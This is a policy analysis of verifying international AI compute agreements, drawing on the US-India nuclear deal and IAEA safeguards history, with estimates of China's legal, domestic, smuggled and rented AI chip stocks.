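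Other rules, such as the one reserving inference for Chinese processors, keep domestic chips in civilian use. Tang and Tran also cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases a minimum number of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. A company that must buy Ascend chips to get H200s leaves fewer domestic chips for the army, so such a rule would hold d down and could in principle push it below zero. Beijing could drop the rule at any time. Tang and Tran think H200 imports may serve as a "temporary bridge" while domestic production grows. If so, d may rise later, when companies have more of the chips they want and less work waiting.

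### India's uranium

A similar dispute took place over nuclear fuel. On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would work to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. India had been cut off for nearly thirty years, after it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

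India's separation plan of March 2006 placed 14 of 22 power reactors, some still under construction, on the civilian side. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied and already subject to safeguards by contract, so the plan added eight, in stages up to 2014. The other eight power reactors stayed outside, along with the reactors that made plutonium for weapons and the fast breeder programme, whose reactors can produce more plutonium than they use. About 65% of power reactor generating capacity would be under safeguards. That percentage is a poor guide to the plan's effect on weapons, because India left out the plants that made weapons material.

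The critics' argument was about uranium. Most Indian power reactors run on natural uranium, and the same Indian mines supplied the power stations and the weapons programme. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, publicly advised India to classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, fuel them with imports, and save its own uranium for making weapons plutonium.

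Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, worked out how much uranium this could free. Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes a year, while the reactors and weapons plants that relied on them needed about 475. India covered the difference from an old stockpile that Mian and colleagues expected to run out by 2007. Under the deal, India could buy about 300 tonnes a year abroad for its safeguarded reactors. The plants outside safeguards would then need only about 380 tonnes of Indian uranium a year. If new mines raised output to between 450 and 500 tonnes, India would have a surplus of roughly 70 to 125 tonnes a year.

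India could use the surplus to make plutonium in one of its unsafeguarded power reactors. The operators would replace the fuel after about a seventh of the usual time, because short irradiation produces plutonium better suited to weapons. A 220-megawatt reactor run this way would use 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32. Using recycled uranium in the other reactors would offset some of the increase, and India might need only part of one reactor's output. In the summary of a July 2006 draft, Mian and colleagues put the possible gain at 60 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 warheads at their figure of 5 kilograms each.

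In the terms of the invented example, India would have imported 300 tonnes and freed 70 to 125 tonnes for weapons, a displacement rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The rest of the imports would have filled a shortage at home, much as unmet demand for chips might absorb H200s. Without the new mines, domestic output would not have covered the remaining 380 tonnes needed, and the rate would have been zero unless India let its power stations run short.

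The draft's summary also said that the deal would let India go from about 7 weapons' worth of plutonium a year to 40 or 50. Most of that increase came from the fast breeder, which Mian and colleagues expected to make 130 to 140 kilograms a year. But the published article acknowledged that India would have kept the breeder outside safeguards even without the deal. Only the extra plutonium from the power reactors resulted directly from the uranium imports, so the claimed increase from displacement was 12 to 20 warheads' worth a year, which is much smaller but still serious.

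But the plan would also reduce India's unsafeguarded production of lower-grade plutonium, which can be used in weapons, though less easily. Mian and colleagues estimated that India's unsafeguarded reactors would produce about 2,200 kilograms of it a year without the plan, and about 1,250 with eight more reactors under safeguards.

### The replies, and what happened

The main reply came from Ashley Tellis, who had advised the Bush administration on the deal. In *Atoms for War?* (2006), he argued that uranium had not been limiting India's arsenal. The two reactors that made weapons plutonium needed only 31 to 38 tonnes of uranium a year, compared with 478 for the power reactors, so India could always have supplied its weapons programme first. Its known reserves were about 78,000 tonnes. An earlier paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War* (2006), estimated that if the eight unsafeguarded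 reactors used a quarter of their cores for weapons production, they would need between 19,965 and 29,124 tonnes over the rest of their lives, well within those reserves.

Tellis accepted that India was short of uranium in 2006, but he attributed the shortage to a lack of mines and mills, which resulted from spending decisions in the early 1990s that India was already reversing. He also noted that India was separating much less weapons plutonium than its reprocessing plants could handle, and concluded that it kept its arsenal small by choice.

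The two sides disagreed less about uranium than it seemed. Mian and colleagues put India's reserves even higher, at about 96,500 tonnes, but they were asking whether India could mine uranium fast enough each year to fuel its reactors, and local opposition was holding up new mines. Tellis was right that India could eventually have built the same arsenal without imports, but imports might have let it do so sooner and without cutting its electricity supply. Similarly, China may one day make all the chips it needs, but until then imports could still free domestic chips for the army.

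Tellis also argued that any trade frees resources. Selling India oil would relieve its demand for uranium too, he wrote, so a ban on everything that might indirectly help weapons would be a ban on trade. He cited the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who wrote in a standard history of the treaty that almost any nuclear assistance is potentially useful to a weapons programme and that the treaty dealt with this by applying safeguards. This is a good argument against treating all displacement as a violation. But imported uranium replaces Indian uranium much more directly than oil does, and a seller can reasonably object to a high rate of displacement while accepting a low one. Robert Einhorn of CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected on those grounds in April 2006, saying that India had gained "desperately needed uranium" while keeping "complete freedom to continue and expand production of fissile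 material for nuclear weapons".

India did import uranium, and Wadhwa (2026) writes that its safeguarded reactors will need substantial imports over several decades. He also reports that a discovery at Jaduguda should extend the mine's life by more than 50 years, which fits Tellis's claim that the ore was there.

The evidence that India used the freed uranium for weapons is weak. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that India's weapons plutonium up to the end of 2014 had come mainly from small dedicated reactors, with a smaller amount from power reactors. That counts against large-scale use of power reactors, but the last of the eight reactors was only due to come under safeguards in 2014, so the full effect of imports would have come later. India does not publish its stocks, and outside estimates are rough. Dyakov's undated paper *Indian and Pakistani Production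 of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Materials* estimates 540 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, plus or minus 180, compared with about 500 in Mian and colleagues' 2006 estimate. That margin of error is as large as two or three years of the extra production Mian and colleagues had feared.

The worry in 2026 is mostly about India's breeder reactor, a type the displacement claim never covered. South Asian Voices (2026), a site that covers security in the region, says the reactor could make 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year outside safeguards, and that Pakistan fears India will eventually have five breeders.

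Accounting for the imported uranium was also a problem. Hibbs (2015), in *Tracking India's Imported Uranium*, warned that if supplier states gave up accounting for their uranium in India, other members of the treaty would conclude that peaceful-use conditions did not matter. Displacement is a separate problem that would have remained even if suppliers had traced every tonne.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

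India put eight of its own reactors under safeguards in return for the right to trade, which reduced the part of its programme that inspectors could not see. A country can buy verified chips without putting any of its existing chips under verification. In the invented example, the state has 1,000,000 unverified chips both before and after the purchase. The H200 licences don't require China to open any domestic data centre to inspectors.

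Reactors also need new uranium every year, so a supplier who stops deliveries can reverse the displacement once India's stocks run out. Chips work for years after delivery. If Washington stopped selling H200s, the ones already in China would keep doing commercial work, and the domestic chips they had freed would remain available for other uses.

Turning freed uranium into a bomb is a long industrial process. A reactor must replace its fuel seven times as fast, and a reprocessing plant must extract the plutonium. Mian and colleagues thought reprocessing capacity might be the main limit on their scenario. A freed chip that suits the work may need only new software and a place on a closed network, so a state could displace chips much faster than India could have displaced uranium, and outsiders would have less to notice. But a freed chip may not suit the work, whereas natural uranium is the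 same from any mine.

Tellis's point that weapons needed only a small part of India's uranium applies to only some kinds of sensitive work. An army that needs a few thousand chips to analyse intelligence can take them from any large stock, and imports would hardly change what it can do. A secret attempt to train a frontier model might need a large part of the country's unverified chips, and would compete with its companies for them. Imports that take over commercial work would make the biggest difference to such an attempt, provided the chips they free are good enough for training.

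## Which claims survive when only some chips are verified

For countries with safeguards agreements like India's, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports each year only that it found no diversion of the material placed under safeguards and no misuse of the safeguarded plants, according to NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). India could have turned its freed uranium into plutonium for warheads, and that finding would still be true. The finding is useful to a country that sold India uranium, but it gives no information about the size of India's arsenal.

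A government that has checked only some of a rival's chips faces the same limit, so it could justify some statements about the rival but not others. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration *correct* if what it lists is true, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out.

### How inspectors learned to ask about completeness

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes the IAEA's task in these states as verifying that their declarations are both correct and complete. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the drafters of the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal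 to inspect only the material that a state reported. Inspectors nevertheless concentrated on that material for the next 20 years.

At each declared plant, IAEA inspectors measured the material that came in, went out and remained, and looked for a shortfall large enough for a bomb, which the IAEA set at 8 kilograms of plutonium. This would catch a state that took material from a declared plant. Officials knew that a state might build a separate programme instead, but they believed inspectors had no way to detect one and thought no government would let foreign inspectors roam its territory. They expected any country whose spies discovered such a programme to tell the IAEA.

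After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with sweeping powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had secretly been developing uranium enrichment and a weapon design. NTI explains that earlier inspections had missed this because the IAEA had no procedure for finding a programme without obvious links to declared plants. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information about where to go. Iraq had in effect kept its weapons work separate from its declared material, so inspectors could check that material without noticing anything wrong.

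North Korea's separation was less thorough. In May 1992 it declared that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste, and by July the results contradicted the declaration. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, as they should have if both came from a single batch. The IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it declared, "grams or kilograms", which could be anything from a laboratory quantity to perhaps enough for a bomb.

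The United States also supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) stated that the agency had never been able to verify North Korea's original declaration.

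Traces in North Korea's declared nuclear material revealed its undeclared work. Verified chips could likewise expose a state that claimed to have trained a published model on them if they could not have supplied enough computing power. But if a state trains a model entirely on unverified chips and keeps it secret, its verified chips carry no trace of that training, and inspectors could miss it, as they did in Iraq.

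The IAEA responded to both cases with a reform programme that began in 1993. Its existing powers allowed some of the new measures, such as unannounced inspections and environmental sampling at declared plants. Others required new consent from states, so in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that adopt the protocol declare more of their nuclear-related activities and admit inspectors to places beyond the declared plants. By 2020, 136 states had a protocol in force.

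Since 2003 the IAEA has limited each conclusion in its yearly statement to what its inspectors could check. If a state has an Additional Protocol and the inspectors are satisfied, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. Without one, it draws a conclusion only about declared material. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counted 46 states without a protocol, and another 60 for which the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed.

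Neither China nor any other buyer has promised foreigners a complete declaration of its chips. A seller can require buyers to be truthful about the chips it sold them, but inspectors have no national declaration to check for completeness.

### Dividing the task for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors, starts from the IAEA's distinction and divides the checking of AI compute into four jobs. For declared uses, inspectors must check that the computing happened as described and that it obeyed the rules, since a state could honestly declare a forbidden project. The other two jobs are to check for undeclared uses at declared data centres and at hidden ones. A complete declaration therefore has to include every data centre and everything that ran there. The paper is limited to large projects, meaning thousands of advanced chips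 working for several months, and has not yet had formal peer review.

They argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a careful violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. The chance of catching a careful violator is then about 20%, and better checks on declared chips would not raise it. This assumes that the violator can use either route equally well. A state forced to use hidden chips may have to accept worse ones, so good checks on declared chips can still make a violation slower or more expensive.

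Not every claim requires all four jobs. The table sorts claims by what outsiders would have to know.

| Claim about | Example | What outsiders must know |
|---|---|---|
| Particular chips | "These 10,000 chips did not train a model above the limit" | What those chips ran |
| A site or company | "Nobody trained such a model at this data centre" | What every chip there ran, with little time unexplained |
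| A whole state | "Nobody in this country trained such a model" | All of the above for its verified chips, and an upper limit on the unverified remainder |
| The balance between states | "We have twice as much compute as they do" | The total compute of both states |

### Claims about chips, sites and companies

A claim about particular chips can hold at any level of coverage, as long as a reliable record shows where they are and what they ran. If a state has 10,000 verified chips and a million others, coverage is about 1%, but such a record for the 10,000 still supports a claim about them.

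The claim also covers only the period since the record began. In May 1994, North Korea hastily removed the fuel from a reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had operated in earlier years. Similarly, if monitoring starts in March, inspectors cannot tell what a chip trained in January unless the owner kept trustworthy logs.

The wording of a claim matters too, because a group of chips could contribute to a forbidden model without training all of it. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can train one large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. The 10,000 chips might then do a tenth of the work and stay below the limit. Inspectors therefore need to check small jobs as well as large ones, though Harack and colleagues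 point out that a random sample would be enough. If a violator split a large training run into a thousand jobs and inspectors checked 1% of all jobs, they would pick at least one of the thousand more than 99.99% of the time, but they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

A claim about a data centre requires inspectors to account for all of its chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 60,000 chip-months of computing over six months. If verified records explain 57,000 of them, at most 3,000 are left for secret work, so a forbidden training run that needed 20,000 could not have taken place there. This claim could be sound even in a country where outsiders check almost nothing else.

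Claims about a company are harder to verify because it can rent chips from others, use a subsidiary or train abroad. Inspectors could account for every chip a Chinese company owns on the mainland and still miss a model it trained on rented chips in Johor. To claim that the company trained no model above the limit, they would need records from everyone who rented computing power to it.

### Claims about a whole state

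To claim that nobody in a country trained a forbidden model, outsiders must show that the compute they cannot account for is too small to have trained one. Two sources add up here. One is the unverified remainder, U. The other is the time on verified chips that records do not explain. If V is the amount of verified compute and r is its unexplained share, the room for a hidden project is

U + r × V

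After its large import, the state from the start of the report has 25,000 unverified chips and 500,000 verified ones, so its coverage is above 95%. If inspectors can explain 95% of what the verified chips did, the unexplained 5% is equivalent to another 25,000 chips, and a hidden project could use the equivalent of 50,000 chips in total. Before the import, when the state had 100,000 verified chips, the same accounting would have left room for only 30,000. The import raised coverage from 80% to 95% but made it harder to rule out a hidden project.

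Baker and his co-authors anticipate part of this problem. They suggest stricter thresholds for each check, perhaps half the limit that applies to the whole state, because a violator could combine two small evasions into one large project.

Outsiders also have to use the highest plausible value of U rather than their best guess. If they believe the state has 25,000 unverified chips but cannot rule out 100,000, they should treat it as having 100,000. Whether that is too many depends on how much compute the forbidden training run needs.

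Even a sound claim of this kind shows only that nobody trained the model within the country's borders. The government may still have paid for training elsewhere or copied a foreign model.

### Claims about the balance

To check a claim that one state has more compute than another, outsiders need to know both totals but not what the chips were used for. Baker and his co-authors make a similar point about a cap on the compute a state may own. To verify such a cap, inspectors would need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden data centres, but they could ignore how the chips were used.

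Coverage is more useful here than for any other claim. Suppose outsiders know V exactly, and their estimate of U could be wrong by a fraction e in either direction. If c is coverage, their estimate of the state's total compute could then be wrong by a fraction

e × (1 − c)

If outsiders' estimate of a rival's unverified chips could be off by half, their estimate of the rival's total could be off by 40% when 20% of the chips are verified, but by only 10% when 80% are verified. The estimate improves because outsiders can count more of the chips.

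If 80% of a state's million chips are verified, 200,000 are not. An estimate of the unverified chips that is off by half would be off by 100,000. That error would rarely change a judgement about which state is ahead, but it could hide enough chips to train a forbidden model in secret.

Exporting verified chips to a rival raises coverage and makes the rival's total compute easier to estimate, but it also increases that total. A government mainly worried about the balance of compute may be worse off after the sale, even if every chip stays where it should.

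### How a clean record misleads

Suppose a minister tells parliament that all 500,000 of a rival's imported chips passed inspection, that none trained a model above the limit, and that these chips make up 95% of the rival's compute. All of this may be true, but it doesn't show that the rival has almost certainly not trained such a model, as she concludes, because the rival could have segregated the training onto the other 5%.

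How far the clean record should lower her suspicion depends much less on the 95% than on how likely she thinks it is that the rival would keep a covert project off the verified chips. Suppose she began with a 20% suspicion that the rival had such a project, and the inspectors would notice any part of it that ran on verified chips. If she is sure that the rival would keep the project off those chips, she would expect a clean record whether or not the project existed, so her suspicion should stay at 20%. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival would manage this, her suspicion should fall to about 18%, and at 50% it should fall to about 11%.

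In 1995 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, used an old joke, retold by Rockwood, to describe inspectors who look only at what is declared. A man searches for a lost key near a street lamp because it is easier to look there, though he isn't sure that is where he lost it.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Harack and colleagues explain why it is harder to verify that something does not exist than that it does. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks one, it would have to provide many kinds of evidence, and some doubt would remain. It can let inspectors see everything a particular team does, but it can't easily show that no other team exists.

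Inspectors start from declarations, which give them a limited number of statements to test, and search separately for omissions. The supply of chips is also finite, so the more of a state's chips inspectors can account for, Harack and colleagues argue, the fewer remain for forbidden work. This holds when inspectors bring existing chips under verification and know roughly how many the state has. It does not apply to new verified imports, which leave the number of unverified chips unchanged. Secret chip production would also undermine the calculation, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge, although a state that puts more money and skilled people into its known factories has less of both for secret ones.

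In the early 2010s, some governments challenged the IAEA's authority by arguing that inspectors could not verify that a state had no undeclared material, since nobody can prove a negative. Blix had already conceded in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood answers that inspectors can still look for signs of undeclared work, and that finding none after a serious search is evidence. In 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative in Iraq. But it had searched and found no sign that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme, so it could conclude, correctly and with high confidence, that Iraq had not.

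The Security Council could give those inspectors such strong powers because the country had been defeated, and no one could impose the same powers on China or the United States. The example shows that a thorough search can justify a negative claim, but inspectors with fewer powers would have less reason for confidence.

Governments have accepted agreements they could not fully verify. In 1988 George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told senators considering a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he judged the treaty's layers of checks sufficient. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. For chemical weapons, by contrast, states held out for decades until they had solved verification.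 Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand strong verification for AI if they believe a secret violation could threaten their security.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might consider 90% confidence enough. How good a search must be to reach that level depends on how suspicious a government was beforehand. If it starts with a 20% suspicion of a covert project, a search that finds nothing lowers that to 10% only if the search had at least a 56% chance of finding a real project. If it starts at 50%, the search needs at least an 89% chance. So the same inspections could satisfy two states that mostly trust each other but not two rivals.

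If a rival segregates its secret work, all of that 56% or 89% has to come from searching for undeclared chips. A search that would reliably find 100,000 of them in one building might easily miss 5,000.

An agreement can at least reduce what inspectors have to prove once they find something. Nuclear safeguards agreements also cover diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA need not show that missing plutonium went into a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise treat any large undeclared cluster as a violation, whatever its owner trained on it. A state's refusal to admit inspectors could also count against it, as North Korea's did.

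## How large the unverified part of China's compute is

Outsiders can check almost none of the AI chips in China, so the unverified part is about as large as the country's whole stock. Analysts estimate that stock by adding up the chips that reach China through each channel. Legal sales appear in company accounts, but smuggled chips are harder to count because smugglers try to leave no records.

The most complete count comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. More than a third of that is compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. This rented compute should be counted separately, because the chips are outside China and their owners answer to other governments.

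*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 452,000.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
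| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| **Inside China, with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure** | **1.8 million** | |
| **Inside China, with Epoch AI's smuggling figure** | **2.0 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

### Chips that China bought legally

American companies sold China a series of chips, each designed to fit the export rules at the time. Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Over the following year they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which had slower links between chips, and then about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted that chip in April 2025. ChinaTalk is most confident in these figures because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

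Measuring in H100e makes the H20 row look small. An H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million of them come to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, legal imports would come to about 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000. For an analyst worried about an army running models, the unverified stock is therefore probably larger than the table shows, though the table is the better guide for training.

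### Chips that China designed

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba comes next with an estimated 470,000 chips sold, but these are weaker and total only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk warns that nobody has shown how much of their rated speed Chinese chips deliver in practice.

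Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI describes a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in 2024 and 2025. Chips built this way are already in the Chinese-design row, so a separate row for chips made abroad through intermediaries would count them twice. Foreign parts make Ascends easier for outsiders to count, though not easier to verify. If a foreign factory made the dies, outsiders can use its records to work out the maximum number of chips Huawei could have built from them.

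Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026 (880,000 H100e). The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number of chips in 2026. Half of the 2026 chips are a version of the new Ascend 950 with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. About 510,000 more depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory needed for training, which Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

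Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend on Chinese memory makers and on the parts it can smuggle. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could reach around 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using Chinese memory alone. Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 is less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce, but it adds almost 50% to the AI compute that was in China at the end of 2025.

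### Smuggled chips, counted from both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China and then be sold inside the country. Epoch AI made one estimate of smuggling from the supply side and another from the buyers' side.

For the first, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of smuggled or missing chips. The twelve cases range from a student with six A100s to operations worth billions of dollars, and they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute.

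The Super Micro case, which involved dummy servers and counterfeit labels, is the larger one. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, went to a company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the total did. Epoch AI therefore uses a range from half to all of the total. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

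The second large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that C4ADS, citing press reports, describes as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they would add about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly where they are, and Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation. Singapore questioned a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, but The Korea Times reports that it did not find enough evidence to charge her.

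The count of 86,000 also comes from Nvidia, whose relationship with Megaspeed is under scrutiny in Congress. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia's top lawyer whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to raise Megaspeed with the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". This is a committee's summary of a private interview and does not show that the inventory was wrong, but it is a reason to want someone other than the seller to do the counting.

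Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for cases that never became public. The result was a median of about 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It used a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington had banned the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. The resulting median was about 700,000 H100e.

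Epoch AI blended the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases, and got 660,000 H100e with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The result is closer to the resale estimate, even though that estimate had less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging draws from them pushes the median up.

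Averaging also narrows the range. The diversion estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale estimate from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and so tend to offset each other. These two partly overlap, since the dealers the Financial Times found may have been selling the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Someone who needs a safe upper limit should probably use 2.3 million rather than 1.6 million.

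### Why the detection rate matters most

Suppose that 150,000 H100e from the public cases reached China. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 H100e if those cases are 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they are 25%, and 1.5 million if they are 10%. The estimate therefore varies eightfold with the assumed share, although the evidence is the same.

Epoch AI's median estimate for this detection rate is 25%, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on studies that put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than some other illicit goods. An investigator who catches a regular smuggler can go through old invoices and find shipments that nobody noticed at the time.

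By the same argument, estimates for recent years will also keep changing. The Commerce Department had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public, and other investigations may now be under way but not yet public. That indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Customs records offer a check on these estimates that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of performance in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This covers only one route, and trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, so it can't settle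 the total, but it makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

### How independent the estimates are

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) made the first of these estimates, with a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled two smuggling routes, small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies set up as fronts. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total, although CNAS considered those claims unreliable.

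ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the resale half of its model. Because the three estimates are not independent, their similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, that error partly carries over to the other two.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk agree more closely on the number of smuggled chips than on their total computing power. Epoch AI's cumulative median is 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 378,000, a gap of 23%. The gap is 47% in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about two and a half H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times both support the assumption that a large share were Blackwells. Training on these chips may be difficult, since Nvidia does not service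 smuggled hardware.

### Checks on the total

ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its known models, and got a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. The companion article then assumed that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time, because some chips are in reserve, in transit or idle between jobs, which gave a total of 2.8 million. The two articles reached the same number independently, but the companion's estimate depends heavily on that 20%, which comes from conversations and commonly proposed figures. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

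Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. That is a little over 1 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for legally purchased chips and Huawei chips add up to about 1.2 million H100e. The two totals are close, as expected, since much of ChinaTalk's data came from Epoch AI.

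A Chinese official claimed in a speech that the country's AI compute had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025, according to a reader of ChinaTalk's article. An H100 delivers about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and about two in 8-bit, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e if the speech used 16-bit figures and about 800,000 if it used 8-bit. The higher total is not far below the estimates for chips inside China. It is unclear whether an official count would include smuggled chips.

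### Compute rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It added up data centres built abroad for Chinese companies, chiefly a ByteDance cluster in Johor, and scaled up the total to allow for unreported arrangements. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%. None of the four largest American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

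Rented chips matter for sensitive work if Chinese developers can train large models on them. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in communicating with distant data centres mostly prevents this, but that seems doubtful, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips inside the cluster. Engineers in Beijing need only send the data once and issue instructions. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

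China's overseas compute may soon be the part that outsiders can check best. Nvidia requires overseas neoclouds to use its tracking tool, and the Commerce Department's November rule requires data centres abroad to identify the end users behind customers in China. Neither measure applies to the 2 million H100e on the mainland.

### Chips that Washington approved and chips that arrived

Legal imports could have changed this picture in 2026. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, forecast that about 60% of the compute China acquired that year would be legally imported H200s. He expected about 25% to come from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China through intermediaries. He forecast a total equivalent to 320,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 to 3.5 H100s,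 depending on the measure, so the total is roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e.

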